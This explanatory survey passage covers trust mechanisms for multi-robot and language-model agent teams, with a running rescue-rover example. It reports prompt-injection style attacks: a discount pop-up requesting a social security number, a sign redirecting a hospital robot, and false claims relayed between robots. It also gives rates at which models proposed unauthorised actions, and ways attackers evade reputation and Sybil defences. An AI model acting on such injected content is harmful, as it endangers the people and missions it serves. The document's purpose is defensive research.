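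*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020), a set of slides from the same research, adds digital signatures to the orders. If an opponent captured a vehicle and made it attack a neutral ship, investigators could use the signatures to prove that no commander had authorised the attack. The signatures wouldn't prevent the attack, because in this scenario the opponent has already disabled the vehicle's safeguards. Lost messages are also a danger, because even one may have carried a permission that later actions depend on. Brutzman and Blais suggest that ships, aircraft and ground systems keep a shared ledger of all messages to reveal any gaps. In 2020 the ledger and the field tests were still future work.

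### Biba's model and the lowest input

So far each level belongs to a sender, but the rover acts on conclusions drawn from several senders at once. Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s provides a rule for such mixtures. Integrity here means how far one can trust data not to be corrupt. In the strict version of the model, a program may not write to data above its own level or read data below it. In another version, a program may read lower-level data, but its own level then drops to match. *SPA* (2026), a design for long-running software agents, states the principle that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs.

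For conclusions, this gives a simple formula:

*level of a conclusion = min(level of input 1, …, level of input n)*

Suppose the operator has given the rover a rule that a corridor is passable if the gas is below 10% of the explosive limit, the width is over 0.8 m and the floor is intact. The rover treats the operator's rules and its own sensors as level 3. For corridor 3 it has these inputs:

- the operator's rule: level 3;
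- "width 1.1 m", from the rover's own laser scanner: level 3;
- "gas at 4%", from drone C, an attested member: level 2;
- "floor intact", from drone B, an authenticated member: level 1.

The conclusion "corridor 3 is passable" therefore has level min(3, 3, 2, 1) = 1. If entering a corridor requires level 2, the rover stays out. It can't drop drone B's statement, because the rule doesn't apply without it. The low level also carries over to any conclusion the rover draws from this one, such as "the shortest route to the survivor runs through corridor 3".

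The formula controls who can influence a decision, but the level it assigns doesn't estimate how likely the decision is to be right. If three inputs at level 2 are independent and each right 90% of the time, all three are right only about 73% of the time, but a conclusion drawn from them still has level 2.

Several 2026 designs apply the same rule to software agents that run on language models. *Flowsh* (2026) reduces the scale to two labels, trusted and untrusted, and permits an action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. *Agent libOS* (2026) gives combined data the lowest integrity among its inputs but the highest secrecy, since a mixture of public and secret data is still secret. *Kairos* (2026) extends the rule to storage by giving whatever an agent writes the merged labels of everything it has read so far. Otherwise the rover could copy drone B's statement into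 its notes, read them later and treat the statement as its own observation.

A single number also loses information about where a conclusion came from. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, a derived item keeps the tags of all its sources. If the operator later finds that drone B was compromised, these tags would show which of the rover's conclusions depended on it.

### Sinking labels and checks that raise them

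The drawback of this rule is that labels can easily fall but can't rise again. Suppose a tenth of the items that reach the rover are at level 1 or below. If a plan draws on 20 items picked at random, the chance that all of them are above level 1 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Most plans would then have a trust level too low to act on.

The problem is worse when a language model does the planning. In the corridor example, the rover can list the four inputs it used. A language model takes in its whole context at once, and *Kairos* calls tracking individual values through it an open problem. The cautious solution is to count everything in the context as an input, and *Agent libOS* never drops a label just because the model seems to have ignored part of its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the context's label can quickly become too restrictive. As a remedy,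 it describes using a second, isolated model to handle untrusted text so that the planner never sees it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents sometimes need to follow outside documentation, which strict labels would block. It suggests that a signature from a known maintainer might justify a looser label. But a signature doesn't show whether a floor is intact.

For facts about a building, a better remedy is a check the designer has specified in advance. The rover could drive to the entrance of corridor 3 and scan the floor with its own depth camera. If it finds the floor intact, "floor intact" becomes a level 3 statement, and the conclusion rises to min(3, 3, 2, 3) = 2, which is enough for the rover to enter. The check has to test the statement itself, using inputs at a high enough level. It must also cover the whole claim. If the camera sees only the first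 four metres of floor, only the statement about those four metres rises to level 3. Drone B stays at level 1, because one correct statement doesn't show that its next one will be true.

Robots on a search may not have time to check everything. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) considers a fleet whose operator has accepted a false claim about obstacles. The robots treat the claimed obstacles as provisional. Some go to inspect them, some detour around them for now, and the rest keep to their routes. The robots give priority to inspecting claimed obstacles on routes that some robot still has to travel. The example shows that a claim can need checking even after a human has approved it.

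### SAFEFLOW

In *SAFEFLOW*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a complete system for assigning and raising trust labels for agents that use language models. Each user, agent and outside source has a numerical level, and a lower number means more trust, the reverse of the rover's scale. Information inherits the level of its source. A receiver may act on information at its own level. It may read less trusted information, but may not act on it until the information passes a check. It can't see information that is more trusted than itself.

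These rules can block communication permanently, which Li and colleagues call deadlock. As a remedy, they propose a verifier with a higher trust level than anything else in the system. Before raising the trust level of a piece of information, the verifier checks that the content is harmless, relevant to the user's task and free of private data, and that the log shows how it got there. It can also lower a source's trust level after misuse, or raise it if the source has a good statistical record.

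The SAFEFLOW tests ran ten models in 332 scenarios built around screen images, many with traps such as a pop-up that offers a discount in exchange for a social security number. Without SAFEFLOW, the models took unsafe actions in 56% to 79% of scenarios and completed 5% to 31% correctly. With it, they took no unsafe actions and completed 92% to 99% correctly.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from the labels. At the start of the tests, the user and the outside environment both had level 3 and the agent had level 2, so the system's rules required a check before the agent could act on either the user's request or the pop-up. The labels did not distinguish the two, so the verifier had to. The verifier was itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and an attacker who can fool it can get a label raised.

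Using the single number for both trust and secrecy would also cause problems in a rescue team. A less trusted drone could not see a gas warning from a highly trusted operator until the verifier released it. Separate labels for integrity and secrecy, as in Agent libOS, avoid this.

### Labels for robots that plan with language models

A robot that plans with a language model may read signs, hear speech and receive messages, and any of these can contain something that looks like an order. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each item with its source, authorisation level, time, evidence of integrity and what it may influence. Another robot's claim would need independent verification before it changed the team's shared picture of the world. The proposal is a research agenda, and the design has not been tested. Communication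 between robots has also been little studied, with only 4 of the 58 attack studies and 4 of the 61 defence studies in the paper's survey covering it.

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) built and tested part of such a system. Their example is a hospital robot with a signed mission to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. Going there is physically safe, so a collision check would not prevent it. In their design, the robot may use text from its camera to learn about its surroundings but not to change its destination, which requires a newly signed mission even if the notice is true. The signed mission also names the robot, so nobody can reuse it on a stronger robot. Riskier actions need approval from two or more people.

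The language model proposes actions, and a separate program compares each one with the signed mission. In 240 trials with misleading instructions, the language models proposed an unauthorised action 109 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 23 of 120 trials and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program rejected all 109 actions, and in a separate test it accepted all seven legitimate ones. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet tested it in ROS 2 or in a robot simulator.

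One early failure shows the limits of the method. The written mission omitted the condition that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the program accepted an unwanted return. It rejected the same action once the condition was added. A wrong position estimate could cause a similar failure, since a robot will apply the permissions for Room 101 if its estimate wrongly places it there.

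Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, studied messages between robots that plan with language models. They found that an honest robot could repeat an outsider's claim as if it were a normal status report. Their defence checks each claim and attaches a warning if nothing verifies it, but still delivers the message. In tests with a single language model and three ways of organising the team, this reduced the average rate of safety violations from 70.0% to 36.6%. It worked better against outsiders (from about 71% to 31%) than against a compromised team member (from about 69% to 42%).

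A warning can fail because the model that reads it may still act on the claim. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) tested two methods on a small model: labelling the source of each item, and controlling which items reached the model. On clean input, the model gave 45 correct answers out of 64. Adding five contradictory summaries reduced this to 32, even though each item's source was labelled. When a gate kept the summaries out, the number stayed at 45. This is weak evidence about larger models, since this one was so unstable that swapping the answer letters changed its judgement in 19 of 32 cases. But it fits the result from the hospital robot, where enforcement happened outside the language model. For the rover, a safe design would keep the trust level in ordinary program code that the planner cannot override, and use warnings to the planner only as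 an addition.

### Are fixed levels too coarse?

A fixed trust level gives drone C's gas readings as much trust as its corridor widths, even if its gas sensor is failing and its laser scanner is excellent. The level also goes out of date between checks. If the rover requires fresh attestation every ten minutes, an attacker who takes over a drone at a random moment can act for five minutes on average before the next check, and can continue after it if the takeover leaves the measured software unchanged.

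Hayat, Reeve and colleagues, in *Information Security Implications of Autonomous Systems*, similarly object to military systems that protect all information in an operation at one high level. They propose access rights that depend on a machine's role, the time, the place and the current risk. In their example, an unmanned aircraft returning from reconnaissance meets another, which requests the enemy's location. The second aircraft proves its identity and role with a certificate signed by a commander they both trust. It then receives only information about the period and area its role requires, and nothing if the risk of interception is too high. The designer can also prepare fallback rights for missions that don't go to plan, for example when a machine has to replace a lost one.

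Their proposal covers only who may *read* information, and they report no results. The same idea could govern what a machine may influence. Drone A, for example, might be allowed to clear corridors in the east wing until 15:00 but not in the west wing. Such permissions depend on a trustworthy clock and position data. Two machines may also calculate different levels of risk, a problem that Hayat and colleagues leave open. With finer permissions, the designer has to write more conditions and is more likely to forget one, as happened with the hospital robot's battery.

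The objection is therefore a good reason not to use one permanent level for everything, but levels are still useful. A few coarse ones are easy to check and can serve as upper limits, with narrower permissions and expiry times within them. Levels should be quick to lower and slow to raise, because wrongly demoting a drone wastes some time, while wrongly promoting one may mean losing the rover.

None of this gives a reason to lower the trust level of a compromised drone that still has valid keys, approved software and an unexpired permission. *Trust Management Considerations For the Cooperative Infrastructure Defense Framework* (2009), which concerns software agents that guard computer networks, proposes looking for malicious agents by gathering further evidence about them. For a drone, the most direct evidence is its behaviour.

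## Estimating trust from behaviour and radio signals

Suppose drone C has sent the rover ten gas reports, all correctly signed. The rover later measured the gas in the ten corridors itself, and its readings agreed with eight of the reports and contradicted two. This record gives the rover evidence about drone C that no certificate can provide, and the rover can turn it into a trust score.

### Counting confirmed and refuted reports

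A common way to do this comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for ratings of buyers and sellers in online trade:

*score = (confirmed + 1) / (confirmed + refuted + 2)*

Drone C's score is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.75. The added 1 in the numerator and the final 2 in the denominator mean that every sender starts as if it had one confirmed and one refuted report. A new sender therefore scores 0.5, and a single lucky report raises its score to 0.67 instead of 1.

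The method takes its name from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the sender's true reliability is, given the counts. The score is the mean of that curve and doesn't show how wide the curve is. A drone that the rover has never dealt with scores 0.5, and so does a drone with 50 confirmed and 50 refuted reports, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The rover should store both counts along with the score so that it can tell the two apart, since it makes sense to test the first drone and ignore the second, which is wrong half the time.

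Some errors are more serious than others, so the rover could count a false all-clear as five refuted reports. Jøsang and Ismail similarly allow feedback on a valuable transaction to carry more weight. If both of drone C's errors were false all-clears, its score would drop to 9 / (8 + 10 + 2) = 0.45.

To apply the formula, the rover has to find out which reports were right, and it can only check the corridors it enters. A drone that reports gas in every corridor keeps the rover out of them all, so its false warnings may never count against it. Honest drones can also lose points unfairly, for example if a pipe breaks between drone C's measurement and the rover's.

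### A good record followed by bad reports

Suppose an attacker takes over drone B after it has sent 50 correct reports, and the drone then sends five false ones. Its score is still 51/57, or about 0.89, because the formula doesn't account for the change in the drone's behaviour. ElSalamouny (2009) describes the Beta model as static, since it assumes that each sender's probability of success never changes.

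The usual remedy is to give old reports less weight. Before adding each new report, the rover multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, for example 0.9:

- After 50 correct reports, the confirmed count is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … ≈ 9.95 instead of 50.
- The five false reports shrink it to 9.95 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.87 and raise the refuted count to about 4.10.
- The score is (5.87 + 1) / (5.87 + 4.10 + 2) ≈ 0.57.

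Two more false reports would bring it below 0.5. Without forgetting, that would take 51 false reports.

The price is that honest service fades as well. With a factor of 0.9, the two counts together can never exceed 10, so even a perfect drone can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92, and 5,000 correct reports earn it almost nothing more than 50. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, give a rule of thumb for choosing the factor:

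*factor = 1 − 1/m*

Here *m* is the number of reports over which the sender's behaviour should stay roughly the same. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten reports and 0.99 to a hundred. But with 0.99, drone B's score after its five false reports would still be 0.87, hardly better than with no forgetting.

Buchegger and Le Boudec also let the counts decay while a machine is inactive, which moves its score back towards 0.5. This gives a second chance to a drone whose faulty sensor has been replaced, but also to an attacker who waits.

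An attacker can also adapt to the forgetting factor. If drone B sends one false report in every ten, its score with a factor of 0.9 moves between about 0.79 and 0.87. That may be high enough for the rover to keep relying on it, and the attacker can save the false report for the most dangerous corridor. Because the score is an average over past reports, it offers little protection against a sender that chooses when to send false ones. The rover still needs trust levels to limit the effect of any one report.

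### Second-hand trust

The rover may never have worked with drone C, while drone A has worked with it all morning. Drone A can pass on what it knows, but the rover should discount this by how far it trusts drone A. Jøsang and Ismail do so by turning a sender's counts into three shares that add up to 1:

*belief = confirmed / (confirmed + refuted + 2)*

*disbelief = refuted / (confirmed + refuted + 2)*

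*uncertainty = 2 / (confirmed + refuted + 2)*

The score equals the belief plus half the uncertainty, which gives the same number as before. To use drone A's opinion of drone C, the rover multiplies drone A's belief and disbelief by its own belief in drone A. The remainder becomes uncertainty.

Suppose the rover has confirmed eight of drone A's reports and refuted two, so its belief in drone A is 8/12, or about 0.67. Drone A has confirmed 18 of drone C's reports and refuted none, so its belief in drone C is 18/20 = 0.9. The rover's second-hand belief in drone C is then 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6, with no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.4. This gives drone C a score of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, compared with the 0.95 that drone A gives it. The 18 reports drone A confirmed count for as much as three the rover had confirmed itself. If the opinion passed through one more drone with the same record as drone A,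 the score would fall to 0.7. As the chain grows, the score approaches 0.5, the score of a stranger.

Under this method, the rover treats praise from a distrusted drone as uncertainty, never as evidence against the drone being praised. This is sensible because, if the rover reversed such claims, an attacker who knew this could lower the rover's trust in a reliable drone by praising it.

The rover can add up the discounted counts from several drones if their opinions rest on separate observations. If drones A and B both base their opinions on the same ten reports, adding their counts includes those reports twice. Buchegger and Le Boudec's system prevents the most obvious form of this double counting by having machines pass on only what they have observed themselves, not scores that already include others' opinions.

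False praise is an old problem in online trade. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Compromised drones could likewise give one another high ratings, or ruin an uncompromised drone's score by falsely reporting bad behaviour.

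Buchegger and Le Boudec object that Jøsang and Ismail treat good performance as proof of honesty about others. Drone B might measure gas perfectly while falsely telling the rover that drone C is unreliable. Their method therefore gives each machine two scores, one for how well it does its job and one for how honestly it reports on others. The rover accepts observations from a machine with a good honesty score, and accepts those from other machines only if they are close enough to its own estimate. Suppose drone B lacks a good honesty score, the rover scores drone C at 0.8, and the largest difference allowed is 0.3. The rover would then reject observations from drone B that imply a score of 0.3 for drone C, but accept ones that imply 0.6. Accepted observations get only a small weight, and each comparison updates drone B's honesty score.

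This test stops crude slander but not a patient attacker, who can keep every false claim just inside the limit and shift the score gradually. Some true warnings also fail the test. If someone takes over drone C, the first drone to notice will send a report that contradicts the other drones' scores for C. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore only reduce the influence of a machine that fails the test and do not punish it.

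### One transmitter, many names

All these counts depend on each machine keeping the same name. Jøsang and Ismail note that a participant with a bad record can change its name and start afresh. A Sybil attacker uses many names at once and can also give itself good ratings. Individual certificates make new names hard to obtain, but a rescue may bring together machines that have never exchanged keys. The radio signal itself can help in such a team.

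A radio signal reaches the receiver directly and also by reflection from walls and other objects. In *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) measured how much power arrived from each direction. The resulting profile depends on where the transmitter is, so two names used by the same transmitter have the same profile. An attacker can put any name in a message, but can't predict exactly how the surroundings will reflect the signal.

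Measuring a signal's direction normally takes an array of antennas that is too bulky for a small drone. Gil, Kumar and colleagues instead fitted a drone with an ordinary Wi-Fi card and two antennas 20 cm apart, then spun it on the spot and used readings from different points in the turn in place of the array. Because an attacker may transmit under each false name at a different power, they used the ratio between the two antennas' readings, which stays the same when a change in power scales both readings equally.

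The drone then gives each sender a confidence score:

*confidence = honesty × (1 − similarity to sender 1) × (1 − similarity to sender 2) × …*

Honesty here means how well the signal's direction fits the position the sender claims. Similarity means how closely its profile matches another sender's. One close match is enough to bring the score near zero. For example, a sender with an honesty of 0.95 and similarities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.9 to three others gets 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09.

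The researchers tested the method indoors with drones and up to ten ground robots, one of which could send messages under several false names. They treated any sender with a confidence score below 0.5 as fake. This caught about 96% of the false names and wrongly rejected about 4% of the honest robots. When the attacker varied its power, a simpler method that compared only signal strength caught 74% of the false names and wrongly rejected 27% of the honest robots. In another test, two drones had to place themselves as close as possible to the ground robots they served. False names pulled the unprotected drones an average of 3.77 m from their best positions, compared with 2 cm when the drones used the confidence scores.

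With a false alarm rate of 4%, a team of ten honest robots would have about a one in three chance of losing at least one, if errors were independent. An honest robot is also at risk when it stands in the same direction as the attacker. In a chamber without reflections, the drone could not tell the two apart when they were in line, and needed them to be about 3 degrees apart. In an ordinary room, reflections let it tell them apart even when they were in line. The method may therefore work better in a damaged building full of walls than in an open field.

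Several attackers could also share a pool of false names and keep swapping them, so that no name keeps a steady profile. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters*, designed a defence for small robots with a single antenna. They attached light, battery-free tags that reflect incoming signals in turn, which makes the received signal depend strongly on the sender's path. In every transmission, the robot looks for each name's closest match among all the others, because a swapped name will still resemble some other false name at that moment. The system caught 96.1% of fake robots and wrongly rejected 5.7% of real ones, and collusion hardly reduced its accuracy. It assumes that honest robots follow clearly different paths, an assumption that fails for two machines driving in convoy.

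Neither method detects an attacker who controls drone B but uses only its real name, because the signal still comes from one machine in one place, as expected.

### Exchanging provisional trust lists

A single robot needs many messages before it can judge noisy radio evidence reliably. Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil (2020), in *Crowd Vetting*, found that robots can reach a correct judgement sooner by comparing notes. Their algorithm has three steps:

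1. Every robot broadcasts several messages. For each message, a receiver gets a number from 0 (probably fake) to 1 (probably genuine) from the radio signal. If a sender's numbers average at least 0.5, the receiver puts it on a provisional list of trusted robots.
2. The robots send one another their provisional lists.
3. Each robot reconsiders every neighbour by majority vote. It counts only the votes of robots on its own provisional list that can also hear the neighbour in question, and a tie counts as trust.

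Suppose an attacker invents two extra drones, D and E. The rover's radio evidence correctly identifies drone E as fake but happens to make drone D look genuine. The rover's provisional opinion counts as a vote for drone D, and drone D votes for itself. Drones A, B and C vote against it. Drone E's vote doesn't count because the rover has already excluded it, so drone D loses by three votes to two.

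Honest robots can still reach correct lists when false robots outnumber them, because they don't count the lists from most of the false ones. In one example, there were ten fake and spoofing robots for every honest one, plus one hidden adversary for every two honest robots. A hidden adversary uses a single name, so its signal looks genuine, but it sends false lists. Each radio observation was right about 83% of the time. With ten honest robots, reaching at least an even chance of correct lists took 22 rounds of messages without sharing and 10 with it. With 1,000 honest robots, it took 43 rounds without sharing and 6 with it.

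The two trends differ because a robot working alone has more neighbours to judge in a larger team, and so more chances to make a mistake. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues show that the following number of observations is enough to judge one neighbour with an error probability of at most δ:

*observations = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)*

ε is the amount by which each observation's accuracy exceeds 50%. With ε = 1/3, 21 observations are enough for a robot to be 99% certain about one neighbour. To be 99% certain of judging all of a hundred neighbours correctly, it must make the chance of error for each one a hundred times smaller, which takes 42 observations of each. When robots share lists, a larger team also supplies more honest voters, whose votes correct individual mistakes.

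The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the rover and drone A are behind the same concrete wall, the wall may distort both their readings, and drone A's vote then adds less evidence than calculated. Among the robots that can hear both the voter and the neighbour, the honest ones must also outnumber the hidden adversaries. If they don't, no algorithm can solve the problem from this evidence. A compromised drone B is a hidden adversary because it passes the radio test and gets a vote, and the algorithm doesn't try to expose it.

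### The cy-trust framework

Past behaviour, radio signals and the opinions of neighbours provide different evidence about the same sender. In *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust*, the published version of their 2023 survey, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2025) propose a common measure for such evidence called cy-trust, short for trust between cyber-physical machines. These machines combine computing with sensors and movement. *Do You Trust Me?*, an announcement of the work by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), defines cy-trust as how much one machine should trust another machine, or a stream of data, when making a decision. Each machine would give the data it receives a value from 0 to 1, which sets how much influence the data has.

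The framework links three questions: what attacks a team faces, what evidence can reveal them, and how the team can keep working under attack. In the 2023 version, Gil and colleagues distinguish three sources of evidence. Hardware can help identify a device, for example through tiny manufacturing differences between chips, which nobody can copy. Radio signals and sensors can check a sender's position, which helps against false positions and Sybil attacks. Context, meaning what is plausible in the situation, can help expose false reports from a genuine machine. If drone C reports clear air while every neighbouring corridor is filling with gas, the report deserves a lower value even though its origin is certain.

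Some researchers treat the trust value for each radio link as a random quantity. One measurement may be misleading, but the average over many should be closer to 1 for a trustworthy link and closer to 0 for an untrustworthy one. If researchers can prove how far apart those averages are, they can calculate how quickly a team of machines will recognise its attackers and how many it can tolerate. This is the main advantage over a score that a designer chose because it seemed reasonable. Using these values to reach a joint decision is a separate problem.

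Cy-trust is more a research programme than a finished method, and some of its parts have been tested more than others. In laboratory experiments described by Harvard SEAS, cooperating robots tried to agree on a direction of travel while other robots attacked them using false identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. The defenders used radio signals to work out which identities shared a transmitter, and over time ignored them. The experiments did not test the use of context to detect false reports. It may also be possible to deceive the sensors. Gil and colleagues cite work in which researchers made nonexistent people appear in radar readings.

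### Cross-checking what robots see

If drone B sends false reports under its real name, the best evidence is often another robot looking at the same place. The October 2026 study *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* presents a method called NeST-Bayes that scores robots and the objects they report together. Each robot broadcasts its position, the direction it faces and a list of objects it has detected. From these data, the method works out what each robot should have been able to see, then records four relations:

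- a robot reports an object within its view;
- a robot does not report an object that should be within its view;
- two robots both report the same object;
- one robot reports an object that another should see but doesn't report.

NeST-Bayes uses a neural network, trained on simulated missions, to weigh agreements and contradictions together. A contradiction can then count for less if it comes from a robot that others often contradict. If agreements simply counted as good and contradictions as bad, three compromised drones that support one another's fabricated reports could outvote one honest drone. For each robot and object, the network produces an evidence value from 0 to 1. The method adds this value to a running confirmed count and the remainder to a refuted count, so a value of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The Beta formula converts the counts into a final trust score,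 and any robot or object scoring at least 0.5 is classed as trusted.

The researchers trained the network on 10,000 simulated scenarios with 5 to 20 robots each, 10% to 30% of them hostile. They compared it with three alternatives: trusting every robot, counting the same four relations by fixed rules, and MATE, an earlier method with hand-designed rules for updating trust. Each test setting had 100 scenarios. In the table, precision is the share of trusted robots that were honest, and recall is the share of honest robots that the method trusted.

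| Setting | Trust everyone (precision / recall) | Fixed-rule counting (precision / recall) | NeST-Bayes (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious attackers | 85.1% / 100% | 88.8% / 86.9% | 86.5% / 92.5% |
| Moderate attackers | 85.1% / 100% | 93.2% / 83.1% | 96.0% / 92.9% |
| Aggressive attackers | 85.1% / 100% | 96.5% / 79.9% | 98.8% / 93.8% |
| 40% to 50% of robots hostile | 62.1% / 100% | 73.8% / 49.3% | 89.1% / 85.9% |
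| Simulated warehouse, 2 of 5 robots hostile | 60.0% / 100% | 87.7% / 61.3% | 92.5% / 92.0% |

The best result, 98.8% precision and 93.8% recall, is for the most aggressive attackers. They do the most to mislead the team, but they are also the easiest to detect because they contradict honest robots most often. Half the training scenarios also contained attackers of this type. Cautious attackers mostly add false objects that other robots already seem to support, and hide real ones that no other robot has reported. Against them, NeST-Bayes was barely better at picking out honest robots than trusting everyone, and fixed-rule counting had slightly higher precision. MATE, at 83.8%, did worse than trusting everyone.

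The method still worked well for judging objects in that setting. Of the objects it accepted, 97.0% were real, compared with 88.3% when the system trusted every robot. This is encouraging for the rover, which can avoid a false all-clear without knowing which drone is hostile. The result is also a reason to keep separate scores for a drone and for each of its reports.

The advantage over fixed-rule counting is clearest when many robots are hostile. Given the same relations, fixed rules recognised only about half of the honest robots, while NeST-Bayes recognised 86%. When the researchers removed the part of the network that passes evidence between robots and objects, recall for robots fell from 95.5% to 75.4% in a mixed set of attacks. When they kept that part but the network no longer distinguished agreement from contradiction, precision fell from 97.2% to 86.8%, close to the 84.7% from trusting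 every robot.

Several assumptions made the task easier than a real search. Robots could misreport objects, but the positions and directions they broadcast were always genuine. A drone in a real search could avoid contradiction by lying about its position, so a team needs a separate way to detect false positions. The robots' reports also had to carry labels that the system could match, if imperfectly, to identify reports of the same object. In the warehouse, the system had the layout and could work out which shelves blocked which views, but it would have no such plan of a partly collapsed building.

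NeST-Bayes also relies on a central module to score the robots. If the rover loses contact with the module behind concrete, it can't get new scores, and an attacker who takes over the module can control every robot's score. The researchers say each robot could run its own copy, but leave this for future work. They tested the method only in simulation.

Cross-checking also needs overlapping views. A robot that no other robot can check keeps its starting score of 0.5, which is just high enough for the system to trust it. This could happen often in a search, where machines spread out to cover more ground. The researchers plan to have robots seek extra viewpoints when evidence is scarce. Until then, it would be safer for the rover to treat an unchecked drone as unknown and require a score clearly above 0.5 before trusting it.

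### Why a good reporter may send a bad rule

Suppose drone A has sent 50 reports about corridors and the rover has confirmed them all, giving drone A a score of 0.98. Drone A then sends its rule about entering corridors without approval. The score is good evidence that drone A's gas sensor and laser scanner work, but weak evidence about the rule, which could lack a condition about the floor even if all 50 reports are correct.

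Buchegger and Le Boudec's reason for separating performance from honesty as a witness also applies to rules. The rover could keep a separate Beta score for the rules it receives from drone A, starting at 0.5. But drones send far fewer rules than reports, so the score would stay uncertain for a long time. After three good rules it would be 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

Scoring the rule itself by its results has a more dangerous weakness, which is that a rule can score well before its flaw is discovered. Suppose the rule leads to disaster in one corridor out of 50, at random. The rover has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of entering 20 corridors without trouble. If it does, the rule will score 21/22, or about 0.95, and the first case that counts against it might be the loss of the rover.

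The other methods can't detect that a rule is missing a condition. A radio profile helps show which transmitter sent the rule, and crowd vetting helps show whether that sender is a separate machine. NeST-Bayes compares reports of objects that two robots should both be able to see, but a missing condition isn't visible from any viewpoint. The rover can still learn something about a drone's rules from a poor score for its reports. If drone C's gas readings have been wrong in a fifth of the corridors, any gas threshold it learned from them is also suspect.

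## Combining reports from machines of unequal trust

The rover often receives several reports about the same thing, and they may disagree. Drone A might report an obstacle in corridor 3 while drones B and C report none. Trust scores help, but the rover still needs a way to combine the three reports into one answer.

### Experts, majorities and weighted votes

Saidi (2023), in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, compares two simple ways four vehicles at a junction could decide whether they have seen a pedestrian. They could all adopt the belief of the vehicle with the best view, judged by distance and viewing angle, but then one mistake by that vehicle misleads everyone. They could instead take a majority vote, but this gives a vehicle with a poor view as much influence as the rest. Saidi suggests consulting only a well-placed subgroup and leaves open how to choose it.

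Whether a rover should follow its most accurate drone or the majority depends on how much the drones differ in accuracy. Suppose drone A is right 95% of the time, drones B and C are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three is right only 88.9% of the time, so the rover should follow drone A. If drones B and C are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 98.1% of the time, so the rover should follow the majority.

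A weighted vote covers both cases. The rover gives each drone this weight, where *p* is the share of its reports that are right:

*weight = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Drone A gets a weight of 2.94. At 70% accuracy, drones B and C get 0.85 each and cannot outvote A even together, but at 90% they get 2.20 each and together can. No other way of combining yes-or-no reports is wrong less often, provided that errors are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the values of *p* are correct.

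A team can combine numerical reports with a weighted average. Suppose the rover travels with four other machines and they need a common heading. The rover's own heading is 90 degrees, and it receives 88, 91, 92 and 180, the last from a dishonest machine. A plain mean of the five values gives 108.2. If the rover weights its own value at 1, the honest machines' values at their trust score of 0.9 and the dishonest machine's value at its score of 0.2, the result is 94.8. But if the dishonest machine has behaved well until now and also scores 0.9, the result is 107.8, hardly better than the plain mean.

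### Discarding extreme values

Another method ignores the senders' records and looks only at the values. *F* is the largest number of bad neighbours that the designer expects any machine to have. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) gives the steps of the usual version, known as W-MSR, for drones that fly in formation:

1. Each machine sorts the values it has received.
2. It removes the *F* highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
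3. It averages its own value with those that remain.

With *F* = 1, the rover drops 180 and 88 and averages 90, 91 and 92 to get 91. This discards an honest value, the 88, but the rover doesn't need to know which neighbour is bad. A false value above every honest one is the highest on the list, so the rover drops it. Any false value that survives must lie between honest values, where it can do little harm.

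Discarding matters more when the team repeats the averaging to reach agreement. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) notes that one robot can drive plain averaging to any value it chooses by never changing its own. If the dishonest machine keeps sending 180 and every machine hears all the others, the four honest machines reach a heading of about 170 after ten rounds. With discarding, they stay within the range of the honest starting values, as *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) also states. In this example, that range is 88 to 92.

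This depends on choosing the right *F*. If the neighbour that sent 92 also sends 180, the rover drops only one of the two 180s and gets 120.3. A larger *F* protects against more attackers but discards more values from honest neighbours.

Discarding outlying reports also suits some questions better than others. It works for agreeing on a common heading, where any value near the middle will do, but it can be dangerous with gas readings. If three drones report 4%, 5% and 5% of the explosive limit and a fourth, next to the leak, reports 40%, discarding the outlier removes the only reading that could keep the rover away from the leak.

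### Which networks allow agreement

Discarding can also prevent honest machines from agreeing. Suppose five honest machines on the ground floor have a heading of 80 and five upstairs have a heading of 100. Each receives headings from all the others on its own floor and from one machine on the other floor. With *F* = 1, each machine discards the only value that differs from its own, so the two floors never agree. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes a similar failure in networks with no bad robots, where robots have too few neighbours. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives an example of a well-connected network in which discarding fails, so more links are not always enough.

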